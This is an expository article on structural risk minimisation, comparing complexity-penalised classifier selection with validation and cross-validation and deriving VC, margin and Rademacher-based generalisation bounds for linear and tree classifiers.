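# Structural risk minimisation with norm-based bounds: choosing a classifier without a validation set

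## Choosing one classifier from several: training error, validation and the best possible choice

Structural risk minimisation (SRM) is a rule from statistical learning theory for choosing one classifier from several. It adds a complexity penalty to each classifier's error on the training data and picks the classifier with the smallest sum. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis set out the principle in a 1974 book. In the norm-based form of the rule, the penalty grows with the length of the classifier's weight vector and with the scale of its inputs.

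A classifier is a function that assigns a label to an input, for instance "politics" or "not politics" to a news story. A learning algorithm produces different classifiers under different settings, so almost every use of machine learning involves choosing between classifiers. Most practitioners set aside some labelled examples and compare the classifiers on those, whereas structural risk minimisation (SRM) makes the choice using only the training examples.

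### Ten classifiers from one training set

Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal (2018), in *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning*, describe a typical case. The data are n documents, each with a label y of +1 or −1 for whether it belongs to a topic. A vector x represents each document, with one entry per vocabulary word; for RCV1, a standard collection of news stories, the vocabulary has 47,152 words. A linear classifier computes the score w·x − τ, where w is a vector of weights and τ a threshold, and predicts the sign of the score. Training looks for the w and τ that minimise

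average loss on the n examples + (λ/2)‖w‖²,

where the loss is a smooth stand-in for counting mistakes. The number λ is the regularisation strength. A large λ keeps the weights small, and a small λ lets them grow to fit the examples more closely. Nobody knows the right value beforehand, so a practitioner solves the problem for, say, ten values of λ and obtains ten classifiers. These ten are the candidates.

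The practitioner wants the candidate with the lowest risk. The risk L(h) of a classifier h is its expected loss on a new example. If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct label, the risk is the probability of a mistake. The empirical risk L̂(h) is the average loss of h on the n training examples, which under the same loss is its training error. The practitioner can compute the empirical risk from the data, but not the risk. To connect the two, the theory assumes that all examples, both training and future, are independent draws from one unknown distribution (the i.i.d. assumption, for "independent and identically distributed"). Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, gives the example of a language model that learns from *The Wall Street Journal* and then has to work on Twitter. The assumption fails in that case, so the guarantees that rest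 on it no longer hold.

### Why the lowest training error misleads

In the running case, choosing by training loss is no choice at all. Lowering λ makes large weights cheaper, so the loss at the solution can only fall or stay where it was, whatever the documents contain. The rule would always return the weakest regularisation on the list. (The count of training mistakes need not fall at every step, but it tends to follow.)

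Bottou and colleagues give the extreme example of a classifier that memorises the training examples and answers arbitrarily on everything else. Its empirical risk is zero, but its predictions on new documents are worthless. The classifier has overfitted, meaning that it has adapted to chance features of the training sample that new examples do not share.

Seldin calculates how much training error can understate risk in a simple example. Suppose a university has 2n students and the task is to predict from a student's ID number whether their birthday falls on an even or an odd day. The learner sees a sample of n students and may choose any mapping from IDs to answers, so it can choose one with zero training error. But that mapping can only guess for the students outside the sample, who make up at least half of the university, so its risk is at least ½ × ½ = ¼.

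Training error can mislead even when no classifier memorises the data. If a classifier is fixed before anyone looks at the data, its empirical risk is an unbiased estimate of its risk, meaning that it is correct on average over samples. This no longer holds when we choose the classifier with the lowest empirical risk, because a low value may reflect a good classifier or a lucky sample. Seldin compares this to picking an archer for a competition after one trial shot each. The more poor archers take part, the more likely it is that one of them hits the bull's eye by luck.

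### Validation selection

The common remedy is to split the data into a training part and a validation part, train all ten candidates on the first, and keep the one with the lowest error on the second. For each candidate considered on its own, the validation error is an unbiased estimate of the risk.

Holding out examples for validation leaves fewer for training. With a single validation example, the estimated error is either 0 or 1, which is useless for comparing classifiers. Keeping only one example for training gives an excellent estimate of the error of a hopeless classifier. Seldin finds no "gold answer" to where the split should fall between these extremes. The selected classifier's validation error is again too optimistic on average, because the same examples were used to select it. An unbiased estimate of its risk requires a third set, the test set, which nobody has used for any decision.

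Cross-validation uses every example for both training and validation, but it takes more computation than a single validation set. In k-fold cross-validation, the practitioner splits the data into k parts of about equal size, trains on all parts but one, measures the error on the part left out, repeats this for each part and averages the k errors. The practitioner then chooses the setting with the lowest average error and trains it on all n examples. *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (Arlot and Celisse, 2018) gives the computation as k trainings per candidate, each on n − n/k examples. Ten values of λ and five folds therefore require fifty trainings, plus the final one. This takes little time for a linear text classifier but may be infeasible for a large neural network.

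Cross-validation also does not turn n examples into n independent validation examples. For example, when labels are fair coin flips, a classifier that always predicts the majority label of its training data has a risk of exactly one half. With two folds, if both halves of the data lean towards +1, the majority label of each half does better than chance on the other half, so both fold errors are below one half. If the halves lean in opposite directions, both errors are above one half. The two errors move together, so averaging them removes less noise than averaging independent errors would. *Minimax Limits of k-Fold Cross-Validation via Majority* (2026) analyses this example exactly and shows that two folds are best, but even then the mean squared error of the estimate is about 1 + 2/π ≈ 1.64 times that of an independent validation set of size n. More folds can increase the error. *The Structure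 of Cross-Validation Error* (2025) places the worst-case squared error with k folds between the orders √k/n and k/n, compared with 1/n for independent examples.

Those are worst cases, and they concern how well cross-validation estimates a risk. *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (2025) treats estimating risk and selecting a model as separate properties. The difference matters here because an error that shifts the estimates of all ten candidates by the same amount doesn't change their order. Seldin judges cross-validation to be fairly robust in practice, although the standard version is a heuristic without a general guarantee and examples can be constructed on which it fails.

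### Oracle selection

A selection rule can be judged against oracle selection, which takes the candidate with the lowest true risk. Arlot and Celisse define the oracle this way and note that no procedure can be expected to match it every time, because it depends on the unknown distribution. By definition, no rule that picks from the same candidates can achieve a lower true risk than the oracle. But the oracle is only the best of the listed candidates, so if all ten values of λ are far too large, it will be poor as well.

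Experiments estimate the true risk by the error on a large test set and treat the candidate with the lowest test error as the oracle, the best available choice. That lowest error tends to be slightly below the oracle's true risk, just as the lowest validation error tends to be below the true risk of the classifier it selects, because each is the minimum of several noisy estimates. The effect is small with a large test set and few candidates, but with a small test set, part of the measured gap between a selection rule's choice and the "best" candidate is noise.

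### What a generalisation bound guarantees

SRM takes its penalty from a generalisation bound, an inequality that caps the risk of a classifier by its empirical risk plus a further term. The simplest one concerns a single classifier h, fixed before the data arrive, with losses between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent bounded quantities, implies that with probability at least 1 − δ

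L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the added term is 0.039, so if the training error is 10 per cent, the risk is at most about 14 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence level refers to the random draw of the sample, because the classifier's risk is fixed. At most one draw in twenty is so unrepresentative that the inequality fails, and nobody can tell from the data whether a particular draw is one of these.

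This bound cannot be used to choose a classifier on its own training data because, as Bottou and colleagues stress, h is then not fixed but varies during training. A five per cent chance of being misled about each classifier can add up to near certainty of being misled about at least one, and selecting for low training error tends to pick that one. The inequality must therefore hold for all the classifiers in a class at once, so that it holds for whichever one is selected.

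For a finite class of M classifiers, dividing the permitted failure probability evenly achieves this. Each classifier gets δ/M, the chances of failure sum to at most δ, and the added term becomes √( ln(M/δ) / 2n ). This term grows slowly with M, because M enters only through its logarithm. With the same n and δ, ten classifiers raise it from 0.039 to 0.051, and a thousand raise it to 0.070. The method is no longer useful in the birthday problem, where M = 2²ⁿ. There ln M grows in proportion to n, so the added term stays above 0.83 however many students the learner observes.

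Setting M = 10 for the ten text classifiers is valid on a validation set, because the ten are fixed before anyone looks at it. It is a mistake on the training set, because a different sample would have produced ten different classifiers, and the bound has to cover every classifier that training could have returned. For linear classifiers with real-valued weights, that class is infinite.

### VC dimension and margin

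Vapnik and Chervonenkis found a way to measure infinite classes. On n given points, infinitely many classifiers can produce only finitely many patterns of labels, and two classifiers with the same pattern have the same training error. What matters is how many patterns the class can produce. The VC dimension, which carries their initials, is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way, for at least one placement of the points. Straight lines in the plane have VC dimension three: they can separate three points in a triangle in all eight ways, and no set of four points allows all sixteen. Linear classifiers on d-dimensional inputs have VC dimension d + 1. With D for the VC dimension, the bound in Seldin's textbook holds for the whole class at once with probability at least 1 − δ:

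L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + √( 8 ln( 2((2n)^D + 1)/δ ) / n ).

Applying this to the news stories raises two difficulties. First, with 47,152 words, D is 47,153, and the added term stays above 1, where it guarantees nothing, until n exceeds roughly six million documents. Second, and worse for choosing a classifier, all ten candidates belong to the same class of linear classifiers, so they all receive the same penalty and their order by training error does not change.

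A useful penalty has to distinguish a linear classifier with small weights from one with large weights, which it can do by using the margin. The margin of an example is how far its score lies on the correct side of the threshold, y(w·x − τ). Dividing it by ‖w‖ gives the geometric distance from the separating surface, so at a margin of 1, a smaller ‖w‖ means a greater distance. Seldin presents a result for the case where all inputs lie within a ball of radius R and ‖w‖ is at most B. Such classifiers can label at most about R²B² + 1 points in every possible way with a margin of at least 1, and this limit does not depend on the number of words. If every document vector has length 1, a common scaling for text, and B = 10, the limit is about 101 instead of 47,153. However, the training error must now count every example with a margin below 1 as a mistake, even if the classifier labels it correctly.

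### Where SRM stands in practice

Early experiments at AT&T Bell Laboratories applied these ideas to handwriting. In *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, Vapnik compared SRM with minimising the training error alone and used zip-code recognition to illustrate improvements in prediction. In *Structural Risk Minimization for Character Recognition*, Guyon, Vapnik and colleagues described SRM as tuning a classifier's capacity to the amount of training data, and used it to improve linear classifiers of handwritten digits.

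Validation nevertheless became the usual practice. Arlot and Celisse name cross-validation and resampling (methods that reuse random subsets of the data) as the most widely used procedures in statistical learning, and say that SRM is often too pessimistic. This is because the penalty covers the largest gap between risk and empirical risk anywhere in the class, and the gap for the classifier that training returned may be much smaller. Bottou and colleagues write that bounds of the VC type are "rarely used directly in practice", since cross-validation experiments are an easier way to estimate the gap. They call SRM widely successful, but they use the name for a procedure that doesn't compute the penalty. It trains a classifier in each of a nested series of classes, each allowing larger weights than the last, and then chooses among the results on a validation set.

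A penalty is still preferable when there are too few labelled examples to hold any out, or when the user wants a guarantee on the risk from the same data that trained the classifier. Both situations arise in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026), which fine-tunes language models to judge whether another model's output is safe. The paper computes a bound whose penalty depends on the compressed length of the fine-tuned part, in bits, rather than on a weight norm. On Egida, a benchmark with 792 training examples, this bound was tighter than one from held-out data by as much as 0.27 when the held-out share was small. The held-out bound became tighter once about 10 per cent of the examples were used for validation. On BeaverTails, with about 300,000 examples, the two bounds never differed by more than 0.03.

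A classifier with a tighter guarantee can still have a higher test risk. Lamb and colleagues also used both methods to choose among nine versions of one judge. On Egida, the version with the lowest bound had a guarantee of 0.394, against 0.568 for the version chosen with a 10 per cent validation split. However, its risk on the test set was 0.204, against 0.168 for the version chosen by validation and 0.153 for the best of the nine.

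## Turning a generalisation bound into a selection rule

A bound that covers one large class gives every classifier in it the same penalty, which is why the VC bound could not rank the ten text classifiers. SRM divides the large class into smaller ones and uses a separate bound for each. For linear classifiers, the smaller classes can be norm balls: all classifiers with ‖w‖ at most 1, at most 2, at most 4, and so on. Each ball contains the previous ones. A classifier with small weights belongs to a small ball, so it receives a small penalty.

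### The procedure step by step

1. Before looking at the data, the practitioner fixes a sequence of classes H₁, H₂, H₃ and so on.
2. The practitioner chooses a total failure probability δ and gives each class k a share πₖ of it. The shares may add up to at most 1.
3. A generalisation bound supplies a penalty pₖ for each class. With probability at least 1 − πₖδ, no classifier in Hₖ has a risk that differs from its empirical risk by more than pₖ.
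4. Training in each class yields ĥₖ, the classifier with the lowest empirical risk in Hₖ. These classifiers are the candidates.
5. The practitioner adds each candidate's penalty to its empirical risk and keeps the candidate with the smallest sum.

As a formula, SRM selects the class

k̂ = argminₖ [ L̂(ĥₖ) + pₖ ]

and returns the candidate from that class, ĥ. For classes with finite VC dimensions Dₖ, Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, gives the penalty, up to a constant factor, as

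√( (Dₖ + ln(1/πₖ) + ln(1/δ)) / n ).

The penalty is therefore larger for a richer class and for a class with a smaller share of δ.

Seldin works out the penalties for decision trees, which classify an input by a series of yes-or-no questions. If the questions are the same for all trees of depth d, a tree is determined by the labels on its 2^d leaves, so there are 2^(2^d) trees in the class. Seldin gives this class the share 1/2^(d+1) and divides it equally among the trees. The penalty is then

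√( ln( 2^(2^d) · 2^(d+1) / δ ) / 2n ).

The table applies this formula with n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05 to some hypothetical training errors.

| Depth | Training error | Penalty | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.240 | 0.054 | 0.294 |
| 2 | 0.170 | 0.063 | 0.233 |
| 3 | 0.130 | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| 4 | 0.100 | 0.094 | 0.194 |
| 5 | 0.090 | 0.121 | 0.211 |
| 6 | 0.085 | 0.162 | 0.247 |

The tree of depth 6 has the lowest training error, but SRM selects the tree of depth 4. The sum also guarantees, with 95 per cent confidence, that the selected tree's risk is at most 0.194.

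The ten text classifiers fit the same scheme. Suppose w minimises the average loss plus (λ/2)‖w‖². No classifier with an equal or smaller norm can have a lower average loss, because it would then also have a lower regularised loss than w. Each of the ten therefore has the lowest average loss in a norm ball whose radius is its own norm. These radii are known only after training, so the practitioner rounds each one up to the next value on a list fixed beforehand.

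Norm balls also make it possible to search all the classes at once. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, a survey of the statistical theory, give the example of support vector machines, which are linear classifiers trained to achieve large margins, often after a transformation of the inputs. If the penalty for a ball of radius r is r/√n, we can choose the ball and the classifier within it together by minimising the average loss plus ‖w‖/√n, which a computer can do efficiently.

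### The oracle inequality

The main theoretical result about SRM has a short proof. The bound for class k fails with probability at most πₖδ. By the union bound, the probability that at least one class bound fails is at most the sum of these probabilities, π₁δ + π₂δ + …, which is at most δ. This holds even for an infinite sequence of classes.

Suppose, then, that all the bounds hold. Let p̂ be the penalty of the selected class. Take any class k, and let h*ₖ be the classifier with the lowest risk in it. Then:

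- L(ĥ) ≤ L̂(ĥ) + p̂, by the bound for the selected class
- L̂(ĥ) + p̂ ≤ L̂(ĥₖ) + pₖ, because SRM selected the smallest sum
- L̂(ĥₖ) + pₖ ≤ L̂(h*ₖ) + pₖ, because ĥₖ has the lowest empirical risk in its class
- L̂(h*ₖ) + pₖ ≤ L(h*ₖ) + 2pₖ, by the bound for class k in the other direction.

Since k was arbitrary, with probability at least 1 − δ

L(ĥ) ≤ minₖ [ L(h*ₖ) + 2pₖ ].

A rich class contains better classifiers, so L(h*ₖ) is low, but its penalty is high. The reverse is true of a small class. By the inequality, SRM does as well as the best compromise between the two, even though the practitioner doesn't know in advance which class offers it. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin explain that it is called an oracle inequality because the result is the same as if an oracle had pointed to the class with the best bound. They also give a version for easier problems, such as those in which some classifier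 makes no errors. In that version the penalties can be much smaller, and the factor 2 becomes 3.

### Why this is weaker than matching oracle selection

The oracle inequality does not say that SRM finds the candidate with the lowest true risk, or one nearly as good. A small change to the proof shows how far apart the two can be. If we skip the third step and apply the bound for class k directly to ĥₖ, we get

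L(ĥ) ≤ L(ĥₖ) + 2pₖ

for every candidate, including the one that oracle selection would take. (This version does not require ĥₖ to have the lowest empirical risk in its class, which matters for classifiers that are hard to train to the optimum.) SRM's choice can therefore be worse than the oracle's by up to twice the penalty of the oracle's candidate. For a tree of depth 5 trained on 1,000 examples, that is about 0.24. If the oracle's risk were 0.10, the inequality would allow SRM a risk of 0.34. With 100,000 examples the allowance falls to about 0.024.

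The inequality is this loose because the penalties only have to be at least as large as the true gaps between risk and training error, not proportional to them. Suppose the true gap in the table above is 0.02 at every depth. The tree of depth 6 then has the lowest risk, 0.105, but SRM still selects the tree of depth 4, which has a risk of 0.120. All the bounds and the oracle inequality hold, but the penalties favour shallower trees even though the true gap does not grow with depth. The loss here is a modest 0.015, and with other numbers it could be larger or zero.

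### Any upper estimate of the error gives a penalty

So far the penalty has come from a bound on a whole class. Bartlett, Boucheron and Lugosi, in *Model Selection and Error Estimation*, showed that this is not necessary. They start from an estimate Uₖ of the risk of each candidate, which may depend on the data in any way. The only requirement is that the estimate rarely falls far below the risk. For some constants c and m and every ε > 0,

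P( L(ĥₖ) > Uₖ + ε ) ≤ c · exp(−2mε²).

The number m acts as an effective sample size. The rule then selects the candidate with the smallest value of

Uₖ + √( ln k / m ).

This is SRM with the penalty pₖ = Uₖ − L̂(ĥₖ) + √(ln k / m). The difference Uₖ − L̂(ĥₖ) estimates how much the training error understates the risk, and the last term is a charge for the candidate's position in the list. If each candidate has the lowest empirical risk in its class, then on average over samples

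E L(ĥ) ≤ minₖ [ L(h*ₖ) + E pₖ ] + √( ln(ce) / 2m ),

where e is the base of natural logarithms. The proof again uses the union bound. Adding √(ln k / m) to the estimate for candidate k divides its failure probability by at least k², and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … is less than 2, so all the failure probabilities together come to at most twice that of a single estimate. The penalty appears once here and not twice, because h*ₖ does not depend on the data. Its empirical risk is therefore equal to its risk on average, and the last step of the earlier proof costs nothing.

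A better estimate of the error thus gives a better guarantee for the selection. The paper's estimates include ones based on the VC dimension, the number of label patterns that a class produces on the actual training inputs, and the largest difference between a classifier's errors on the two halves of the data. Koltchinskii's *Rademacher Penalties and Structural Risk Minimization* gives a reason to prefer estimates that use the data. A penalty based on VC dimension has to hold for every distribution, so it is conservative for the particular one that produced the examples.

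Margins also yield an estimate. Take a linear classifier scaled so that ‖w‖ = 1, with inputs of length at most R, and suppose that it classifies all but K of the n examples correctly with a margin of at least γ. The estimate is then

K/n + 27.18 · √( (R²/γ²)(ln²n + 84) / n ).

This estimate is easy to compute. However, for R/γ = 10, as in the earlier example of unit-length documents and B = 10, the second term stays above 1 until n reaches about 28 million. Bartlett, Boucheron and Lugosi warn that the margin estimates may be much worse than those based on label patterns.

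The theorem also covers validation. If Uₖ is the error on m held-out examples, it meets the requirement with c = 1 by Hoeffding's inequality. For a list of ten candidates, the practitioner can replace √(ln k / m) with the same constant for all ten, which doesn't affect their order, and the rule becomes ordinary validation selection. Both methods therefore have an oracle inequality, so having one is no reason to prefer a complexity penalty to validation. The methods differ in the quality of the error estimate and the number of examples it uses up.

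### The price of choosing after seeing the data

Seldin describes δ as a "confidence budget" that the practitioner distributes among the possible choices. With a share π, the term that Hoeffding's inequality adds to the empirical risk is

√( (ln(1/π) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ).

With equal shares of 1/M, this reduces to the finite-class bound. SRM allows unequal shares, so the bound penalises some choices more than others.

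With an infinite list of classes, the shares must be unequal, but the practitioner chooses how quickly they shrink. The shares 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ... add up to 1, and choosing the 100th item then adds 100 · ln 2 ≈ 69 to the ln(1/δ) in the bound. The shares 1/(k(k+1)) also add up to 1, but choosing the 100th item adds only ln 10,100 ≈ 9.2. With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the added term for a single classifier in position 100 is 0.190 under the first scheme and 0.078 under the second, compared with 0.039 for a classifier fixed in advance. Seldin calls the second scheme "almost as flat as it can be", because it adds roughly 2 ln k, only twice what an equal split among k items would add. The term √(ln k / m) in the selection theorem reflects similar shares, proportional to 1/k². For the decision trees, the scheme hardly matters, because choosing among the 2^(2^d) trees of depth d adds much more than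 choosing the depth.

We can also measure the term ln(1/π) in bits. Suppose every possible choice has a name made of zeros and ones, and no name is the beginning of another. If a name of b bits receives the share π = 2^(−b), the shares never add up to more than 1, and the term equals b · ln 2, or about 0.69 per bit. Naming one of ten classifiers with equal shares takes about 3.3 bits. Naming a tree of depth 5 in Seldin's scheme takes 38 bits: 32 for the labels on its leaves and 6 for its depth. The compressed-length penalty of Lamb and colleagues relies on the same calculation.

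The practitioner must settle the shares, or the names, before seeing the data. Otherwise they could give a one-bit name to whichever classifier happened to fit the training examples perfectly. Hoeffding's inequality covers a failure probability chosen in advance, but not one adjusted to the sample. The same trick is possible with classes. Sterkenburg discusses an objection that the philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober called the subfamily problem. Someone looks at the data, picks a complicated classifier with no training errors and puts it in a class of its own. A class with one member has a very small penalty, so SRM would select it. But another sample would have led to another class, so the bound for a class fixed in advance does not apply.

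### Classes that depend on the data

This restriction is a problem for margins, because the margin a classifier achieves on the training examples depends on where those examples lie. Suppose the first class contains the linear classifiers that separate the training examples with a geometric margin of at least 1, the second those with a margin of at least 1/2, and so on. The same classifier may then belong to the first class on one sample and to the fifth on another, so the classes are not fixed in advance.

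Restricting the norm does not remove the difficulty by itself. The condition ‖w‖ ≤ B depends only on the classifier, but without a margin requirement it does not limit the label patterns that classifiers satisfying it can produce. Multiplying w and τ by 0.01 makes the norm a hundred times smaller and leaves every predicted label unchanged, so a small norm is informative only together with the margins on the data.

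*Structural risk minimization over data-dependent hierarchies* (Shawe-Taylor, Bartlett and colleagues, 1998) extended SRM to classes chosen in response to the data. The extension builds on the standard proof of the VC bound, which uses an imaginary second sample of the same size, the "ghost sample". If a classifier's risk is much higher than its training error, its error on the ghost sample will probably be much higher too, so it is enough to compare errors on two finite samples. For any given pattern of labels on the combined 2n examples, a random division into two halves is unlikely to put most of the mistakes in one half. The union bound then covers all the patterns that the class can produce.

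This argument only requires a limit on how many patterns the classifiers in question can produce on the training and ghost samples together. A quantity measured on the training sample can therefore define the classes if, with high probability, it also limits the number of patterns on both samples. The margin has this property because the ratio R²/γ² limits the relevant complexity. The practitioner can divide δ among the possible levels of complexity in advance, because those levels are known even though the one reached is not, and then apply the union bound as before.

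Shawe-Taylor and colleagues call such a quantity a luckiness function. The practitioner hopes for a large margin, which makes the penalty small, but the bound still holds if the margin is small and the penalty large. Their other examples include the VC dimension measured on the sample. In *Machine Learning with Data Dependent Hypothesis Classes*, Cannon, Ettinger and colleagues (2002) later defined a complexity measure for data-dependent classes in general. They proved that SRM over a hierarchy of such classes is consistent, a guarantee about its behaviour as the sample grows without limit.

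The early margin bounds had very large constants. *PAC-Bayes & Margins* reduced the number of examples needed by a factor of log²n compared with the 1998 result, and reports constants of 9 or 18 where earlier work had 1,000 or left them unstated. Herbrich and Williamson note in *Algorithmic Luckiness* that the luckiness framework still requires a bound for all the classifiers in a class at once, and they extend it to the classifier that a particular algorithm returns.

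The 1998 result became a common theoretical justification for support vector machines because, among the classifiers with no training errors, the one with the largest margin has the best bound. Williamson (2004) questions how much we can conclude from this about that one classifier. A reinterpretation of a PAC-Bayesian bound, which applies to a distribution over classifiers, shows that a large fraction of the classifiers in a suitably chosen class have a small risk, so the classifier with the lowest bound may be one of many good choices.

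### Does SRM justify a preference for simplicity?

SRM resembles Occam's razor, the principle that simple hypotheses are preferable. Sterkenburg argues that the theory justifies this principle, with qualifications. The argument concerns classes that are too rich for a single useful bound but can be split into a sequence of classes with finite VC dimension. The first premise is that SRM's guarantees for such a class (the cap on the selected classifier's risk and the oracle inequality) require trading some fit for simplicity. The second is that one should aim for these guarantees. Sterkenburg's October 2025 version makes the same case, and the June 2026 version adds a theorem supporting the first premise.

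The theorem shows that minimising the training error is not enough when the VC dimension is infinite. Take any classifier in the class as a reference. For a sample size n, choose 2n inputs that the class can label in every possible way, and let the true labels agree with the reference two thirds of the time. Many inputs then occur only once in the sample, and about a third of those have labels that disagree with the reference. A classifier with the lowest training error reproduces these labels. With probability above 1/45, its risk exceeds that of the reference by at least 1/48. This holds for every large n, so no amount of data guarantees a risk close to the reference's under all distributions.

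That rules out one alternative to SRM but not all of them. Sterkenburg acknowledges this and names cross-validation as a possible exception. Validation on held-out examples seems a clearer exception. It has both a cap on the risk and an oracle inequality, by the theorem of Bartlett, Boucheron and Lugosi, and it does not penalise the complexity of the classes. The practitioner must still divide the rich class into smaller ones and train in each. The first premise is therefore more secure for someone who must train on all the examples than for someone who can hold some out.

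The main objection is that the guarantees are relative to the classes and weights (the shares of δ) that the practitioner chose. Dividing the same large class differently gives a different order of preference and an equally valid guarantee, and the theory does not determine which division is best. If every class contains a single classifier, the shares alone determine the penalties, and the practitioner can give a large share to any classifier. Sterkenburg discusses a study by Bargagli Stoffi, Cevolani and Gnecco that compares SRM with minimising the training error over two classes together. The study's bound was better for SRM when the data came from a classifier in the simpler class, and worse when they came from the more complex class. This could suggest that SRM is a good method only where the truth is simple, which would make the justification circular. The philosopher John Norton argues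 along these lines that appeals to simplicity stand in for specific facts about the subject.

Sterkenburg replies that SRM offers a large gain if the order of the classes turns out to suit the problem, and a small loss if it does not. If 100 nested classes have VC dimensions from 1 to 100 and equal shares of δ = 0.05, Sterkenburg's formula gives the 25th class a penalty 44 per cent smaller than a single bound for the largest class, and the 100th class a penalty only 2 per cent larger. The penalty is smaller for 95 of the 100 classes. This is a reason to use some order even without believing that the simple classes contain the truth.

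A small loss doesn't help if the single bound was already useless, so for this case Sterkenburg turns to the cap on the risk. If SRM selects a classifier from an early class, its penalty is small, so its training error is a good indication of its risk. A low training error then suggests that the order suited the problem, and a high one is a reason to try other classes. If SRM selects from a late class despite the large penalty, that also suggests the order was poor. Sterkenburg describes this last step as somewhat informal, because a precise statement would need assumptions about the distribution.

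Whether the penalty measures simplicity is also debatable. VC dimension is a property of a class, not of a single classifier, and it can be counterintuitive. For example, the class of sine curves has only one adjustable parameter, the frequency, but its VC dimension is infinite. The philosopher Gilbert Harman and the engineer Sanjeev Kulkarni prefer to say that SRM balances fit against "something else". Sterkenburg considers VC dimension a natural notion of simplicity, because it measures how many patterns a class can fit and does not depend on how the class is described.

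For the practitioner with ten text classifiers, the argument supports using some penalty, but it does not show that the weight norm is the right way to order the classifiers or how large the penalty should be. Doubling every pₖ leaves all the bounds true and the proof of the oracle inequality intact, but it can change which classifier SRM selects. In the table of decision trees, it would change the choice from depth 4 to depth 3.

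## Penalties for linear and kernel classifiers: weight norm times input radius

When the classes are norm balls, the penalty for each ball must bound the gap between risk and empirical risk for every classifier in it. For the ball of radius B, a penalty of about 2BR/√n is enough, where R is the input radius, the length of the longest input vector. The derivation starts from a measure of how well a class can fit noise.

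### Rademacher complexity

Take n inputs x₁, …, xₙ and give each one a random sign σᵢ, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability and independent of the others. The signs have nothing to do with the inputs, so a function whose scores agree with them does so by luck. The Rademacher complexity of a class F of score functions is the best agreement available in the class, averaged over the signs:

Rad(F) = E max over f in F of (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ f(xᵢ).

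Sutherland (2025), in *Rademacher Complexity*, works out the two extremes. A class with a single function has complexity 0, because on average one fixed function agrees with random signs as much as it disagrees. A class that can produce every pattern of +1 and −1 on the inputs has complexity 1.

Rademacher complexity bounds the gap between risk and empirical risk. The argument uses the ghost sample, the imaginary second sample from the proof of the VC bound. A classifier's risk is its expected loss on the ghost sample, so the expected largest gap in the class is at most the expected largest difference between the losses on the ghost and training samples. Swapping the i-th training example with the i-th ghost example flips the sign of the i-th term of this difference but leaves the joint distribution of the samples unchanged. We can therefore put a random sign in front of every term without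 changing the expectation. Bounding the ghost and training parts separately gives two terms, each equal to the expected Rademacher complexity of the losses, so the expected largest gap is at most twice that complexity.

The largest gap on a particular sample may exceed its average. With losses between 0 and 1, replacing one example changes the largest gap by at most 1/n. By McDiarmid's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's from averages to other functions of the sample, the gap exceeds its average by at most √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) with probability at least 1 − δ. Hoeffding's inequality gave the same term for one classifier fixed in advance, so the Rademacher term is all that searching the class adds to the bound.

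### The complexity of a norm ball

Let F be the linear functions w·x with ‖w‖ ≤ B, and write s for the signed sum of the inputs, σ₁x₁ + … + σₙxₙ. Then n · Rad(F) is the average of the largest value of w·s over the ball, and

- E max w·s = B · E‖s‖, because w·s ≤ ‖w‖‖s‖ by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, with equality when w points along s
- B · E‖s‖ ≤ B · √(E‖s‖²), by Jensen's inequality: the average of a quantity is never larger than the root of its average square
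- B · √(E‖s‖²) = B · √(‖x₁‖² + … + ‖xₙ‖²), because the signs are independent. Expanding ‖s‖² gives terms σᵢσⱼ xᵢ·xⱼ, which average to zero when i and j differ and to ‖xᵢ‖² when they are the same
- B · √(‖x₁‖² + … + ‖xₙ‖²) ≤ B · √(nR²) = BR√n.

Dividing by n gives Rad(F) ≤ BR/√n. The signed sum is a random walk of n steps, each no longer than R, so it typically ends about R√n from its start rather than nR.

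The derivation loses little. If all inputs have length R and no two documents share a word, ‖s‖ equals R√n for every choice of signs, so the complexity is exactly BR/√n. If all n documents are identical, the complexity is about 0.80BR/√n.

The number of words is not in the formula, but it can still affect the result through R. For example, if the d coordinates are independent standard normal variables, the typical input norm is √d, which is about 217 for the 47,152 words of RCV1. The result is independent of dimension only if the input norms stay small as the dimension grows.

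### From scores to mistakes

The complexity of a norm ball concerns scores, whereas the risk counts mistakes. A mistake depends only on the sign of the score, so an arbitrarily small change in a score near zero can turn a correct label into a mistake. The ramp loss replaces this jump by a slope. For an example with margin z = y(w·x), it is

1 if z ≤ 0, 1 − z if 0 < z < 1, and 0 if z ≥ 1.

The ramp loss is 1 for a mistake, as before, and between 0 and 1 for a correctly classified example with a margin below 1. The average ramp loss therefore lies between the training error and the share of examples with a margin below 1.

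Because the ramp's slope is never steeper than 1, the losses have no greater Rademacher complexity than the scores. This is Talagrand's contraction lemma, which Sutherland proves one example at a time. Averaging over the first sign pairs two classifiers, one chosen for σ₁ = +1 and the other for σ₁ = −1, and leaves the difference between their losses on the first example. That difference is at most the distance between their scores. Swapping the two classifiers doesn't change the total for the other examples, so the maximum is the same whether we use this distance or the signed difference in scores. Repeating the step for each example replaces every loss with a score.

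Putting the pieces together, with probability at least 1 − δ, every w with ‖w‖ ≤ B satisfies

L(w) ≤ average ramp loss + 2BR/√n + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

*On the Complexity of Linear Prediction*, by Kakade, Sridharan and Tewari, gives the general form, which multiplies the middle term by the loss's maximum slope ℓ and the last term by its maximum value c. For B = 10 and R = 1, the two added terms together fall below 1 at about 450 examples. The margin estimate in *Model Selection and Error Estimation* needed about 28 million examples for the same ratio of radius to margin.

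Support vector machines minimise the hinge loss, which is 1 − z for every margin z below 1, so it grows as the mistake gets worse. Like the ramp loss, it has slope 1, but on a ball with BR = 32 it can reach 33, which would multiply the last term of the bound by 33. A practitioner can train with the hinge loss and still compute the bound with the ramp loss, because the bound covers every classifier in the ball, however training found it.

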